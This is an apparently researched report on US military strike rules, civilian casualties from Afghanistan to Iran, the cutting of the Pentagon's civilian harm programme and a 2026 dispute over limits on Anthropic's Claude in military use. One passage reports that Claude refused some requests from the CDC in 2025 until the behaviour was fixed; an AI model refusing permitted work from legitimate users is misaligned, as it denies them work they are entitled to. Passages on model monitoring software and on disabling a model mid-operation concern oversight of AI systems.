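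In a speech on 21 August 2017, Trump promised to "lift restrictions and expand authorities". On 3 October, Mattis told both armed services committees that the President had let him change the rules and that he had removed the proximity requirement. He described the old rule slightly differently to each. Military Times reports that he told the Senate committee that strikes had depended on how near the enemy was to Afghan or US-advised special forces. That afternoon he told the House committee that Americans had basically needed to be "in contact with that enemy", a stricter condition and closer to self-defence. The change allowed General John Nicholson, the American commander in Afghanistan, to order strikes on a training camp or on fighters gathering for an attack.

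Mattis explained his reasons in a House Armed Services Committee hearing, published as *U.S. Defense Strategy in South Asia* (2018). He said that Afghan soldiers often had to fight uphill against the Taliban, and that American aircraft could in effect give the Afghans the high ground. He wanted the Taliban to conclude that they could not win and would have to negotiate. General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added that the United States had cut its advisers and combat support "too far and too fast", which had let the Taliban gain territory and inflict heavy losses on the Afghan army.

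These arguments are about lost targets and a weak ally, and they would be just as strong if the Taliban had obeyed the law of war. Mattis did mention that the enemy hid among innocent people, but he gave this as a reason to be careful, and said he did not want the change read as permission for a "laissez-faire use of fire support".

Mattis also announced that he was sending American advisers down to Afghan brigades and battalions. American air support needed American advisers to call it in, and outside the special forces they had worked only at the headquarters of Afghan army corps. Representative Joe Wilson, who had sponsored a resolution under Obama calling for revised rules, had asked only about rules of engagement. Mattis replied that units without advisers had struggled to get air support because of how the advisers were organised, not because of the rules.

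Mattis could drop the proximity requirement with an order, and he said he had done so. Adding advisers would take longer because it depended on more than 3,000 additional troops, who were due to arrive over the following months. Dunford did not expect the full advisory effort to be in place before the spring of 2018.

The two changes also posed different dangers to civilians. Dropping the proximity requirement let aircraft attack more camps and assembly areas, which crews can watch for hours before a strike. Spreading advisers across more Afghan battalions gave those battalions close air support, a kind of strike that Human Rights Watch had found in 2008 to be more dangerous to civilians.

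Linehan saw another risk in the second change. During Obama's troop surge, American platoons had trained observers who could see the target. But an adviser at an Afghan brigade headquarters would often have to rely on Afghan soldiers to mark it, just as the coalition relied on local forces in Iraq and Syria. A Pentagon spokesman answered that the safety of non-combatants was not "something we'll trade or barter to gain a military advantage".

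### Bombs and civilian deaths in Afghanistan

The table compares the number of weapons released, as published by US Air Forces Central Command, with UN counts of civilians killed from the air. The 2018 death counts come from UNAMA. The 2020 counts and the Afghan Air Force's 2019 figure come from UNAMA's *Afghanistan Annual Report on Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict*, and the other counts come from the mission's earlier annual reports. The last two columns do not add up to the total because the UN could not tell whose aircraft was responsible for some strikes.

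| Year | Weapons released | Civilians killed by air strikes | By international forces | By the Afghan Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,337 | 250 | 127 | 85 |
| 2017 | 4,361 | 295 | 154 | 99 |
| 2018 | 7,362 | 536 | 393 | 118 |
| 2019 | 7,423 | 700 | 546 | 115 |
| 2020 | not published at the time | 341 | 89 at most | 234 |

In *Afghanistan's Rising Civilian Death Toll Due to Airstrikes, 2017–2020* (2020), Neta Crawford, a political scientist who co-directs the Costs of War project, calculated from these UN figures that the number of civilians killed by international air strikes rose by 330 per cent between 2016 and 2019. She linked the rise to the looser rules of 2017 and to a decision to bomb more heavily for leverage in peace talks.

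At the October hearing Mattis had said that coalition operations were killing fewer innocent people. The UN figures partly support him. UNAMA attributes 749 civilian deaths to all pro-government forces in 2017, down from 905 the year before. But most of those deaths happened on the ground, and deaths from international air strikes rose slightly that year. In 2018 air strikes killed about as many civilians as in 2014, 2015 and 2016 combined. Clark notes in *Record Numbers of Civilian Casualties Overall, from Suicide Attacks and Air Strikes* that international forces carried out most of those air operations, although the Taliban still caused more civilian casualties than anyone else.

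Afghan pilots explain little of the rise. Their strikes killed 30 more civilians in 2019 than in 2016, while international strikes killed 419 more.

The higher tempo explains much more of the rise in deaths. Aircraft released about five and a half times as many weapons in 2019 as in 2016, and international strikes killed a little over four times as many civilians. For every hundred weapons released, international strikes killed between nine and ten civilians in 2016, fewer than four in 2017, about five in 2018 and more than seven in 2019. Even in 2019, the worst year after the rules changed, crews killed fewer civilians per weapon than in 2016.

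The 2017 changes may still be partly to blame for the deaths even if, as a defender could fairly argue, they did not make crews careless, because Mattis removed the proximity requirement so that aircraft could attack more targets. The faster tempo of bombing is a rival explanation only if bombing would have increased without the changes. Some of the increase might have happened anyway. Linehan reports that the weapons total for August 2017 was already the highest for any month in five years, and Mattis did not say on which day he had changed the rule.

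The change in the rate after 2017 is harder to explain by tempo. Aircraft released almost the same number of weapons in 2018 and 2019, yet civilian deaths from international strikes rose by 39 per cent. The pattern fits the two changes Mattis described. In 2017, when aircraft could attack distant camps but few extra advisers had arrived, each weapon killed fewer civilians on average. As advisers spread through the Afghan army, more strikes presumably supported troops in villages. But a few very deadly strikes could produce the same pattern, and the published totals do not separate planned strikes from close air support.

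The Pentagon acknowledged killing 132 civilians in all its wars in 2019, while the UN attributed 559 deaths in Afghanistan alone to international forces, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *U.S. military killed 132 civilians in wars last year, Pentagon says* (2020). A government that relies on the Pentagon's figure will see much less reason to tighten its rules again.

Deaths from international air strikes then almost stopped. The United States signed an agreement with the Taliban on 29 February 2020, after a week of reduced violence by both sides. UNAMA attributed 120 civilian deaths and injuries to international forces that year, 104 of them before 22 February. Trump's 2017 rules were still in force, but a political decision to stop most of the bombing protected more civilians than any change to the strike rules in these years.

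The Afghan Air Force reportedly flew more to make up for the missing American support. Its strikes killed 234 civilians in 2020, about twice as many as in 2019. Women and children made up nearly two-thirds of the civilians its strikes killed or injured. Civilian deaths from all air strikes still fell by half.

### Urban fighting in Mosul and Raqqa

In Iraq and Syria, the best alternative to looser strike rules as an explanation for the rise in civilian deaths is where the fighting took place. Coalition aircraft released 29 per cent more weapons in 2017 than in 2016, but Airwars estimated that the number of civilians they killed more than tripled, which is far more than the extra bombing can account for. In 2017 the coalition was fighting in west Mosul and then in Raqqa, in crowded streets where Islamic State fighters stopped residents from leaving. A bomb dropped there could kill many more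 civilians than one dropped on a desert road the year before.

Looser approval may have added to the death toll, but the timing makes it almost impossible to measure how much. Townsend changed the procedure in December 2016. Iraqi forces took the rest of east Mosul in January and entered the denser western half in February. Comparing deaths before and after the change therefore also means comparing the two halves of the city. A fair test would compare strikes in similar streets under the old and new procedures, but the coalition published no such comparison.

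Civilian deaths were also hard to count. Airwars estimated that the coalition killed between 416 and 1,030 civilians in Iraq and Syria in the first half of 2019. The Pentagon's report gave 22, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Even the low end of the Airwars range is about nineteen times the Pentagon's figure. Airwars relies heavily on local reports, which can be wrong about who dropped a bomb, and the military often could not confirm deaths in places its investigators never visited, so neither source gives a firm death toll.

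### Biden's suspension and the rules of 2022

On 20 January 2021, the day Biden took office, his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, suspended the authority to approve strikes that Trump had delegated. Outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, the military and the CIA now had to ask the White House before each strike. The order was secret, and the press did not report it until March.

Africa Command carried out no strikes in Somalia for the next six months. Tighter approval rules probably contributed to the pause, but Trump had also pulled most American troops out of the country just before he left office. That left fewer troops to protect and fewer advisers to request strikes.

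The Biden administration suspended Trump's rules within a day of taking office but did not replace them until October 2022. The new memorandum brought back the distinction between areas of active hostilities and everywhere else. It required the President to decide personally, in writing, which places were areas of active hostilities, which made it harder for officials to relabel a place quietly. By then American forces had left Afghanistan, and officials said that only Iraq and Syria still qualified.

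Biden's approval rules were stricter than Obama's. Under the 2013 rules, department heads could add a name to the target list if they all agreed and told the President. The 2022 rules required the President to approve each name and his staff to review the list every year. A strike on anyone not on the list, such as an unnamed group of fighters, needed a special exception.

Biden's memorandum still left considerable room for strikes outside its standard rules. Like Trump, Biden could approve exceptions in advance as part of a country plan. The White House also excluded from the rules any strikes in lawful self-defence of American personnel, or of foreign partners under attack or facing an imminent attack. This mattered most in Somalia, where Africa Command described many of its later strikes as collective self-defence of Somali troops. Those strikes did not need the President to approve a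 named target. The 2017 rules also stayed in force for each country until officials adopted a new plan for it.

Neither Obama nor Trump made his rules binding on himself or his successors. Obama's 2013 guidance preserved the President's power to approve lawful strikes outside it, and Trump's 2017 rules kept the President's "prerogative to authorize action inconsistent with this guidance". Both texts also state that they create no rights enforceable in court. Trump could therefore loosen Obama's limits, and Biden could restore and tighten them, without a vote in Congress.

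## Civilian protection is built up and then cut, 2021 to 2026

The Pentagon's programme to prevent, investigate and answer for harm to civilians, known as civilian harm mitigation and response, had a firmer legal basis than the presidents' strike rules because Congress had put two parts of it into law. Both parts still existed when the United States went to war with Iran in February 2026, but nearly nine-tenths of the programme's staff were gone.

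### The Kabul strike and the 2022 plan

In August 2021, as American troops were leaving Afghanistan, a US missile in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives, including seven children. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin apologised. ProPublica reports that this strike and a *New York Times* investigation of earlier air strikes led him to adopt reforms that people inside and outside the military had wanted for years.

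They could cite many earlier cases. In 2015 an American strike team mistook a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz for a Taliban target, and a gunship fired on it for more than an hour, killing 42 people. After the battle for Raqqa, researchers at the RAND Corporation found that military leaders too often dismissed reports of civilian deaths and rarely learned from strikes that went wrong. The reform began in Trump's first term, when his defence secretary, James Mattis, ordered a review of the procedures and Congress, in 2018, told the Pentagon to write a department-wide policy.

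Austin released his plan on 25 August 2022. It contained 133 actions, due by the end of September 2025, under 11 objectives:

1. Set up a steering committee of senior officials.
2. Open a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence for research, training and advice.
3. Put civilian protection into doctrine, plans, training and exercises.
4. Give the people who choose targets a better picture of civilian life nearby.
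5. Reduce misidentification of targets and the mental biases that contribute to it.
6. Standardise reports of harm and keep them in one database.
7. Set common procedures for assessing and investigating harm.
8. Revise the guidance on acknowledging harm and helping victims.
9. Include civilian protection in American aid to foreign forces.
10. Include it in operations alongside allies.
11. Create dedicated jobs for the work.

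None of these objectives changes whom troops may attack or caps the number of civilian deaths. The programme mostly gave commanders information. Suppose planners want to bomb a building they think is a headquarters. *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026) describes how specialists would watch who goes in and out, estimate how many civilians are nearby and ask whether a smaller bomb would be enough. They might find that the building is actually a school.

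The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022) gives both moral and military reasons for protecting civilians. The military reason is that battlefield successes "may ultimately end in strategic failure" if troops take too little care of civilians. McChrystal made much the same argument in 2009 about Afghanistan, where the war was for villagers' support. But the 2022 plan also covers high-intensity combat, according to *Defense Department Releases Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (Gluck and Han, 2022). In a war fought mostly from the air, American troops may have no villagers to win over, so the military benefit is less obvious.

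### What Congress put into law

The 2018 law required the Pentagon to put a senior civilian official in charge of a policy on civilian casualties. The policy had to cover how the military would record and investigate allegations, how the public could submit them, and how commanders would learn from mistakes. The Pentagon issued the policy five years later, in December 2023, as Instruction 3000.17.

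In December 2022 Congress required the Secretary of Defense to operate the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* gives the Center nine functions, such as storing information on civilian casualties and recommending training, and requires it to publish an annual report. The law sets no minimum staff or budget for the Center. It also does not require specialist teams at the regional commands, which plan and carry out the strikes, so those teams existed only under policy.

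### Hegseth's case

Pete Hegseth, who served as an Army National Guard infantry officer in Iraq and Afghanistan, argues from the viewpoint of a soldier under fire. In his 2024 book *The War on Warriors*, he recalls a military lawyer in Iraq telling his unit not to shoot a man carrying a grenade launcher until the man pointed it at them. Hegseth says he told his platoon to ignore the advice. He asks why Americans should lose lives to satisfy international tribunals, and whether enemies would reconsider their brutality if Americans treated them the same way. Only the last point depends on what the enemy does, since rules that get soldiers killed for nothing would be bad against any enemy.

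As secretary he told hundreds of generals and admirals that there would be "no more politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". He wanted "maximum lethality, not tepid legality", a phrase quoted in *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026). In his January 2026 memorandum on military AI, he likewise objected to suppliers' limits that are stricter than the law. On 2 March 2026, two days into the war with Iran, he promised "no stupid rules of engagement".

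Critics of the civilian harm programme add that the law of war and the military's targeting procedures already protect civilians. They told ProPublica that more oversight "could have a chilling effect" on commanders who need to adapt quickly. There is some support for this concern from Afghanistan, where Petraeus found in 2010 that layers of approval were causing his troops to lose targets.

But those complaints were about orders that stopped soldiers from shooting, while the 2022 plan mainly added analysts, training and records. The commanders it was supposed to inhibit also wanted to keep it. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Hegseth's staff that the programme had "enhanced our precision and accuracy, making us more lethal". Commanders tend to defend their staff and budgets, but the programme cost only about $80 million a year across all the commands.

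### Strike authority, lawyers and a poll of commanders

Biden's 2022 rules required the President to approve each named target outside areas of active hostilities. Early in 2025 the new administration lowered the level of approval needed for lethal strikes and broadened the categories of people troops could target. ProPublica reported these changes, citing more than a dozen current and former officials, nearly all anonymous, but did not say which ranks gained the authority.

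The number of US strikes in Somalia rose from 21 in 2024 to at least 125 in the first year of Trump's second term. As in Afghanistan in 2017, the change in authority coincided with a decision to fight harder, so these figures do not show how much the change in authority contributed to the rise.

In February 2025 Hegseth also dismissed the military's top judge advocates general, the senior uniformed lawyers, whom he has called "roadblocks". The Spokesman-Review points out that commanders, not lawyers, sign the rules of engagement, so firing lawyers does not loosen any rule, but it may affect the advice commanders get. A junior lawyer who has just seen her service's top lawyer fired could be slower to tell a general that a strike is unlawful, though outsiders would be unlikely to see this.

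The Daily Herald reports that officials received an order on the administration's first day to submit plans for the Center's "disestablishment". Hegseth then polled the senior commanders on three options: cutting 65 per cent of the staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, or ending the civilian harm programme.

Nine commanders chose the 65 per cent cut, and the heads of the nuclear and cyber commands rejected all three options and asked to keep the full programme, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). The article says every commander "rebuffed" the idea of cuts, which is a fair reading even though nine chose a very large one, because the poll offered nothing milder. Central Command asked to keep all 16 of its specialists and warned that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification".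 The Joint Staff also supported the programme. The Army's civilian leadership, which was responsible for running the Center, called it redundant and wanted to abolish it.

### Cuts without an announced decision

The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that by April 2026 Hegseth had still not announced a decision on proposals that the Army and his policy office had sent him in February 2025. Even without an announced decision, the steering committee stopped meeting, the Army stopped paying for the database, and specialists left or took other jobs. One command had given up most of its civilian harm staff and duties by March 2025. An official at another command said the command did not want to spend resources on a programme that might soon change.

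In 2010, Petraeus's subordinates had made his rules stricter than he intended because they feared investigations. In 2025, Hegseth's subordinates dismantled much of a programme because they expected him to end it. In both cases, the written policy was a poor guide to the rules or support that troops had in practice.

On 29 May 2025 the Pentagon also asked Congress to repeal the legal requirement to operate the Center, and in June it proposed a budget that cut the programme's money and posts. Congress left the requirement in place. It provided $11.6 million for 2026, according to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report*, whose author works for the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group. The Pentagon had estimated in 2024 that the plan needed $72.8 million. The article could not establish whether officials had spent the $11.6 million on civilian protection.

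Reports of the staff losses vary widely, mainly because some cover only the Center and others cover the whole programme. The Center's figures come from an unreleased Pentagon report that Turse (2026) describes in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*.

| What the figure counts | Before the cuts | After the cuts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Center only | 40 | 9 (seven civilians and two troops) | Turse |
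| The whole programme | A little under 200 | About two dozen, some part-time | Defense One |
| The whole programme | More than 150 | About two dozen | Fadel and Bowman |
| Central Command's team | 16 | 1 | Defense One |
| Central Command's team | 10 | 1, before "a handful" of posts were refilled for the Iran war | ProPublica |

The figures for the whole programme include the Center's staff. The two starting totals may differ because one counts everyone assigned to the work and the other counts only the specialists.

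### The inspector general's findings

The inspector general's office began its evaluation in October 2024, before Trump returned to office, and published it in May 2026. It found that the Pentagon had mostly completed six or seven of the 11 objectives by February 2025 (the report gives both numbers) and partly completed the others. The Pentagon had not fully completed any of them by the September 2025 deadline.

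Some of the failures came before the cuts. The steering committee did not say who was responsible for each action until December 2024, two years after its first meeting. Fourteen parts of the department had trouble hiring and training qualified people. The Army said the database would be ready for first use in October 2025, but people who tested it found it unusable. The programme Hegseth cut was therefore late and unfinished, which makes it harder to estimate how many lives the full version would have saved.

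The report's central legal finding is that the department "may not comply" with its own instruction on civilian harm, a policy that federal law requires, because it lacked many of the people and tools it needed. Just Security goes further, calling the cuts violations of policy and law. Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army secretary, "You are in violation of the law right now". Wes Bryant, the Center's former chief of harm assessments, called the report a "whitewash" that played down the damage, according to The Intercept (2026). Bryant is a harsh critic of Hegseth, who forced him out.

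Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, replied that the department was obeying both laws. He said that it had the senior official for civilian casualties required by the 2018 law, and that the Center, which the 2022 law required it to operate, still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance.

The inspector general rejected this argument. The 2018 law also requires the official to oversee compliance with the policy, and the 2022 law assigns the Center specific work. The abandoned database alone was meant to support three of the Center's nine functions. On this reading, which fits the text better than Colby's, an office with a few employees satisfies the law only if it can carry out its functions.

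But the inspector general can only recommend, and the recommendations remained unresolved. The law barred Hegseth from closing the Center without Congress, but it did not stop him from letting its staff fall from 40 to nine and leaving those nine with little influence. Two defence officials told Turse that the remaining staff could not investigate major incidents such as the school strike in Iran. Bryant said the department had kept a small part of the programme mostly so that it could say it was following the law.

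A minimum budget or number of staff would have made the Center harder to weaken, but commanders could still have ignored it. Even so, the law kept the office in existence, so a later secretary, or the same one under pressure, could rebuild it.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. Counts of the dead range from more than 150 to at least 175, including about 120 children. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel 2026).

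The school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images from 2013 show both in the same compound, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to CNN reporting relayed in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

On 7 March Trump told reporters, without offering evidence, that Iran had hit the school in Minab. Four days later The New York Times (2026) reported that a US military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible. The paper had already verified a video of a Tomahawk missile hitting the base beside the school. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told a House committee that his staff had matched only one allegation of civilian deaths in the war,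 the one at Minab, to a US strike.

Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. An official told CNN, in a report carried by Egypt Independent, that the review then took longer because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. In July, senators demanded the full investigation in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2026). At the end of August, Central Command still described the investigation as ongoing.

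### What caused the strike

There is strong evidence that the United States hit the school, but much less evidence about why, and most of that comes from anonymous officials.

Old intelligence is the best-supported explanation for the mistake. One of CNN's sources said, "It was obviously old info." According to press reports that the senators cite, an analyst had noted as early as 2019 that the site no longer appeared to be a naval facility. If so, someone in the American system had the right information seven years before the strike, but it never reached the people who chose the target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated information in this way shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The law of armed conflict requires those precautions, so the failure would violate the law as well as policy.

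Thin staffing may have contributed, and Thompson and colleagues report that CNN's sources thought it probably did. Former members of the programme told ProPublica that they would have spent months before a war mapping civilian life around likely targets and checking the no-strike list. That work should catch errors such as misidentifying a school beside a naval base. Central Command had predicted more misidentification when it argued against the cuts.

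But the error already existed when the programme was at full strength. The school had been behind its own fence since about 2016, and nobody corrected the record in 2023 or 2024. A team of 16 might have found the error in the weeks before the war, depending on how it chose which of thousands of targets to check. The public evidence doesn't settle whether the school was on the no-strike list.

Looser rules of engagement are a less convincing explanation. No published American rule allowed troops to bomb a school full of children, and planners who believe a building belongs to a naval base will expect few civilian deaths there whether the rules are strict or loose. A rule requiring recent images of every target might have prevented the strike, but the rules for the Iran war are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether Hegseth had removed such a requirement. The change in strike authority mattered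 only if a more senior officer would have asked for newer intelligence.

Some people blamed AI for the strike, but Thompson and colleagues describe this as speculation. Officials told The New York Times that the strike probably reflected a common human error. An AI system using the same database could have repeated the old entry just as an analyst could, so the old data does not show whether AI was involved. The AI assistant that the Center was developing was meant to speed up assessments of civilian harm, not to choose targets.

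The effect of the cuts is easier to see in the response to the strikes. At a Senate hearing in May, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked Cooper about public reports of nearly 40 strikes on Iranian schools and hospitals. He said Central Command had not looked into them, although Pentagon policy required it to, according to Just Security. Five days later he told the House committee that he had spent the weekend reviewing them with his staff and that only Minab matched. A weekend is very little time to check nearly 40 incidents in a country at war, though a fully staffed team might have reached the same answer, since many of the strikes were Israeli.

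### The 153 deaths acknowledged for 2025

In August 2026 the Pentagon acknowledged that its operations had killed 153 civilians in 2025. According to Defense One, all of them died in the spring air campaign in Yemen, which also wounded 243 civilians, and two strikes caused most of the deaths. In April 2025 one strike in Yemen hit a migrant detention centre and killed at least 61 migrants. Hegseth had described the campaign as "executed with ruthlessness".

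CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's figure excludes deaths from American attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Just Security puts those deaths at nearly 200 since late 2025, some of them in 2026, and calls the victims civilians. The administration says the boats carried drug traffickers whom it may lawfully attack. The exclusion therefore rests on a disputed claim about the victims' legal status rather than a lack of information about who died.

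Every acknowledged death was in Yemen, so the count also includes none from the more than 100 strikes in Somalia. Villagers there say a strike in September 2025 killed Omar Abdullahi, a respected elder who mediated between clans. The US military said it had attacked a weapons dealer. The deaths at the school in Minab belong in the count for 2026.

### A plan to restore part of the programme

Colby told the inspector general that no compliance plan was necessary, but four months later, in April 2026, he sent Hegseth a proposal to restart the programme with 70 full-time staff. It would let all the regional commands rebuild their teams and move the Center from the Army, which wanted to be rid of it, to the Joint Staff. Colby wrote that this would be enough to handle investigations, reports to Congress and payments to victims. The commanders Hegseth had polled in 2025 supported the proposal.

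Seventy people would be about 35 per cent of the original programme. Nine of those commanders had chosen that option in early 2025, before the strikes in Yemen and Iran. One defence official told ProPublica, in the article that Defense One carried, that the programme would be "dead" without the commanders.

Hegseth had not signed the proposal by 31 August 2026, Fadel and Bowman reported. Signing it would restore the posts but would not bring back the former staff. The Pentagon had needed more than two years to hire and train much of the programme's staff, even with the support of a defence secretary and Congress.

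## Limits on military AI meet the same pressure, 2012 to 2026

The Pentagon has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since November 2012, when Ash Carter, then deputy defence secretary, signed Directive 3000.09. In June 2026 President Trump ordered Hegseth to update it. Hegseth had already tried to remove separate limits that the AI company Anthropic had placed on the military's use of its model, Claude. The Pentagon can change the directive alone because it is an internal order, but it needed Anthropic's consent to change limits set by contract. Anthropic refused, and the dispute went to court.

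### Two reviews and a waiver

The current version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has chosen. Designers of both kinds must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

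The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice, but it bans no weapon outright. Michael Horowitz, whose office handled the 2023 revision, told reporters at the time that the directive contained no such ban and called the revision "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

If the Navy wants a robot boat that finds and sinks enemy missile boats on its own, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it before formal development begins. They check that the boat will stay within the time and area its commander intends, and will break off or ask an operator if it can't. They also check that the design accounts for the danger to anyone who is not a target, and that the Navy has plans for testing and a preliminary legal review.

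Before the boat enters service, the three officials review the results, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the research chief. They want realistic tests, trained operators, a clear way to switch the system off and a finished legal review. If the Navy later makes substantial changes to the boat's algorithms or intended targets, the boat has to go through both reviews again.

The directive exempts some weapons from the reviews, including semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised guns that automatically shoot down missiles headed for a crewed ship. It does not apply at all to mines or cyber weapons.

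In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive both reviews. The directive does not define "urgent" or set a time limit on the waiver. After such a request, the deputy secretary could let the Navy field the boat in wartime without either approval. The general requirement for human judgment and the separate duty to have lawyers review new weapons would still apply. A waiver works much like lowering strike authority in an air campaign, because the standard stays the same but fewer people check whether it is met.

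The standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is loose. In 2016 American diplomats described the phrase as deliberately vague, because the right level depends on the circumstances, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The article also gives the example of a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, which scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones may hunt the tanks one by one, and the Pentagon still counts the tanks as a "specific target group", the swarm remains semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. Officials could loosen the policy considerably just by reading that phrase broadly, as presidents did with the label "area of active hostilities".

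The directive describes weapons that choose their own targets and explains how to get them approved. It does not require a human operator in the loop, though a Pentagon official told NOTUS in June 2026 that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

Even so, the policy lasted. The 2023 revision lengthened it from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits, Breaking Defense reported. As of July 2026, there were no reports of the United States fielding an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, according to Just Security. The policy was nearly fourteen years old by then, though for much of that time the technology was too unreliable for the limit to hinder commanders much. That is now changing. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but in 2023 the company's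 chief executive said an operator still had to make the final decision to attack. If only policy prevents such a weapon from attacking on its own, a change in policy could quickly remove that limit.

### "Any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026, seven weeks before the war with Iran, Hegseth issued an AI strategy in which he told officials to approach risk "as if we were at war" (Department of War, 2026). He called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

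Petraeus had done something similar in 2010, when he forbade his subordinates to add restrictions to his directive without his approval. But he kept his own strict limit on bombing houses, whereas Hegseth's memorandum removed the suppliers' limits without replacing them. Hegseth also told the Pentagon's AI office to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memorandum.

His main argument was that military AI was a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment here means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people want from it.) He set up a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly under the research and engineering chief and can waive any requirement not in a statute. The memorandum does not mention Directive 3000.09, but the directive is not a statute, so the board could arguably waive the reviews it requires.

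### Anthropic's two prohibitions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the limits placed on it. For the commercial version, Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs software that detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and requires customers to accept a usage policy.

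Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, had weaker protections. Its monitoring software scored the risk of each request but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited two uses, "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

Both prohibitions were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the military used the model, though the model's training might have led it to refuse some requests.

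An engineered limit had caused trouble once, in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The refusals were built into the product, but Anthropic was willing to change them, which made them easier to deal with than the two sentences in the Pentagon's usage policy.

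In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its department-wide AI platform, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI had made things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

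Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated for the Pentagon. He later said Anthropic's leaders had told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception. During the war against the Islamic State, General Gersten had also phoned to ask for exceptions, but he was calling his own commander. Michael described Anthropic's offer as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage policy.

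### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to the undisputed account of an Anthropic executive who was there, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label for companies whose products might expose government systems to sabotage. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

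Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution" and told every federal agency to stop using its products, with six months for the Pentagon to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The war with Iran began the following day, and NOTUS says Claude reportedly helped organise 1,000 attacks in the war's first 24 hours. The two prohibitions did not keep the military from using Claude heavily in this war, though they might have hindered it in a later one.

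Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It was based on a four-page memorandum by Michael, who argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also complained that the company wanted terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law" and had become hostile in the press. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

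Other companies were more accommodating. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic, and Google agreed to "any lawful use" terms in April. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". Whether or not he was right, a customer with several suppliers does not need all of them to accept its terms.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, so two courts heard the case. In March the court in California temporarily blocked the designation made under a 2010 law on national security systems. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to pause the other, made under a 2018 procurement law. The war had made it harder for Anthropic to get a quick remedy because, MeriTalk reports, the Washington judges weighed financial harm to one company against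 court interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

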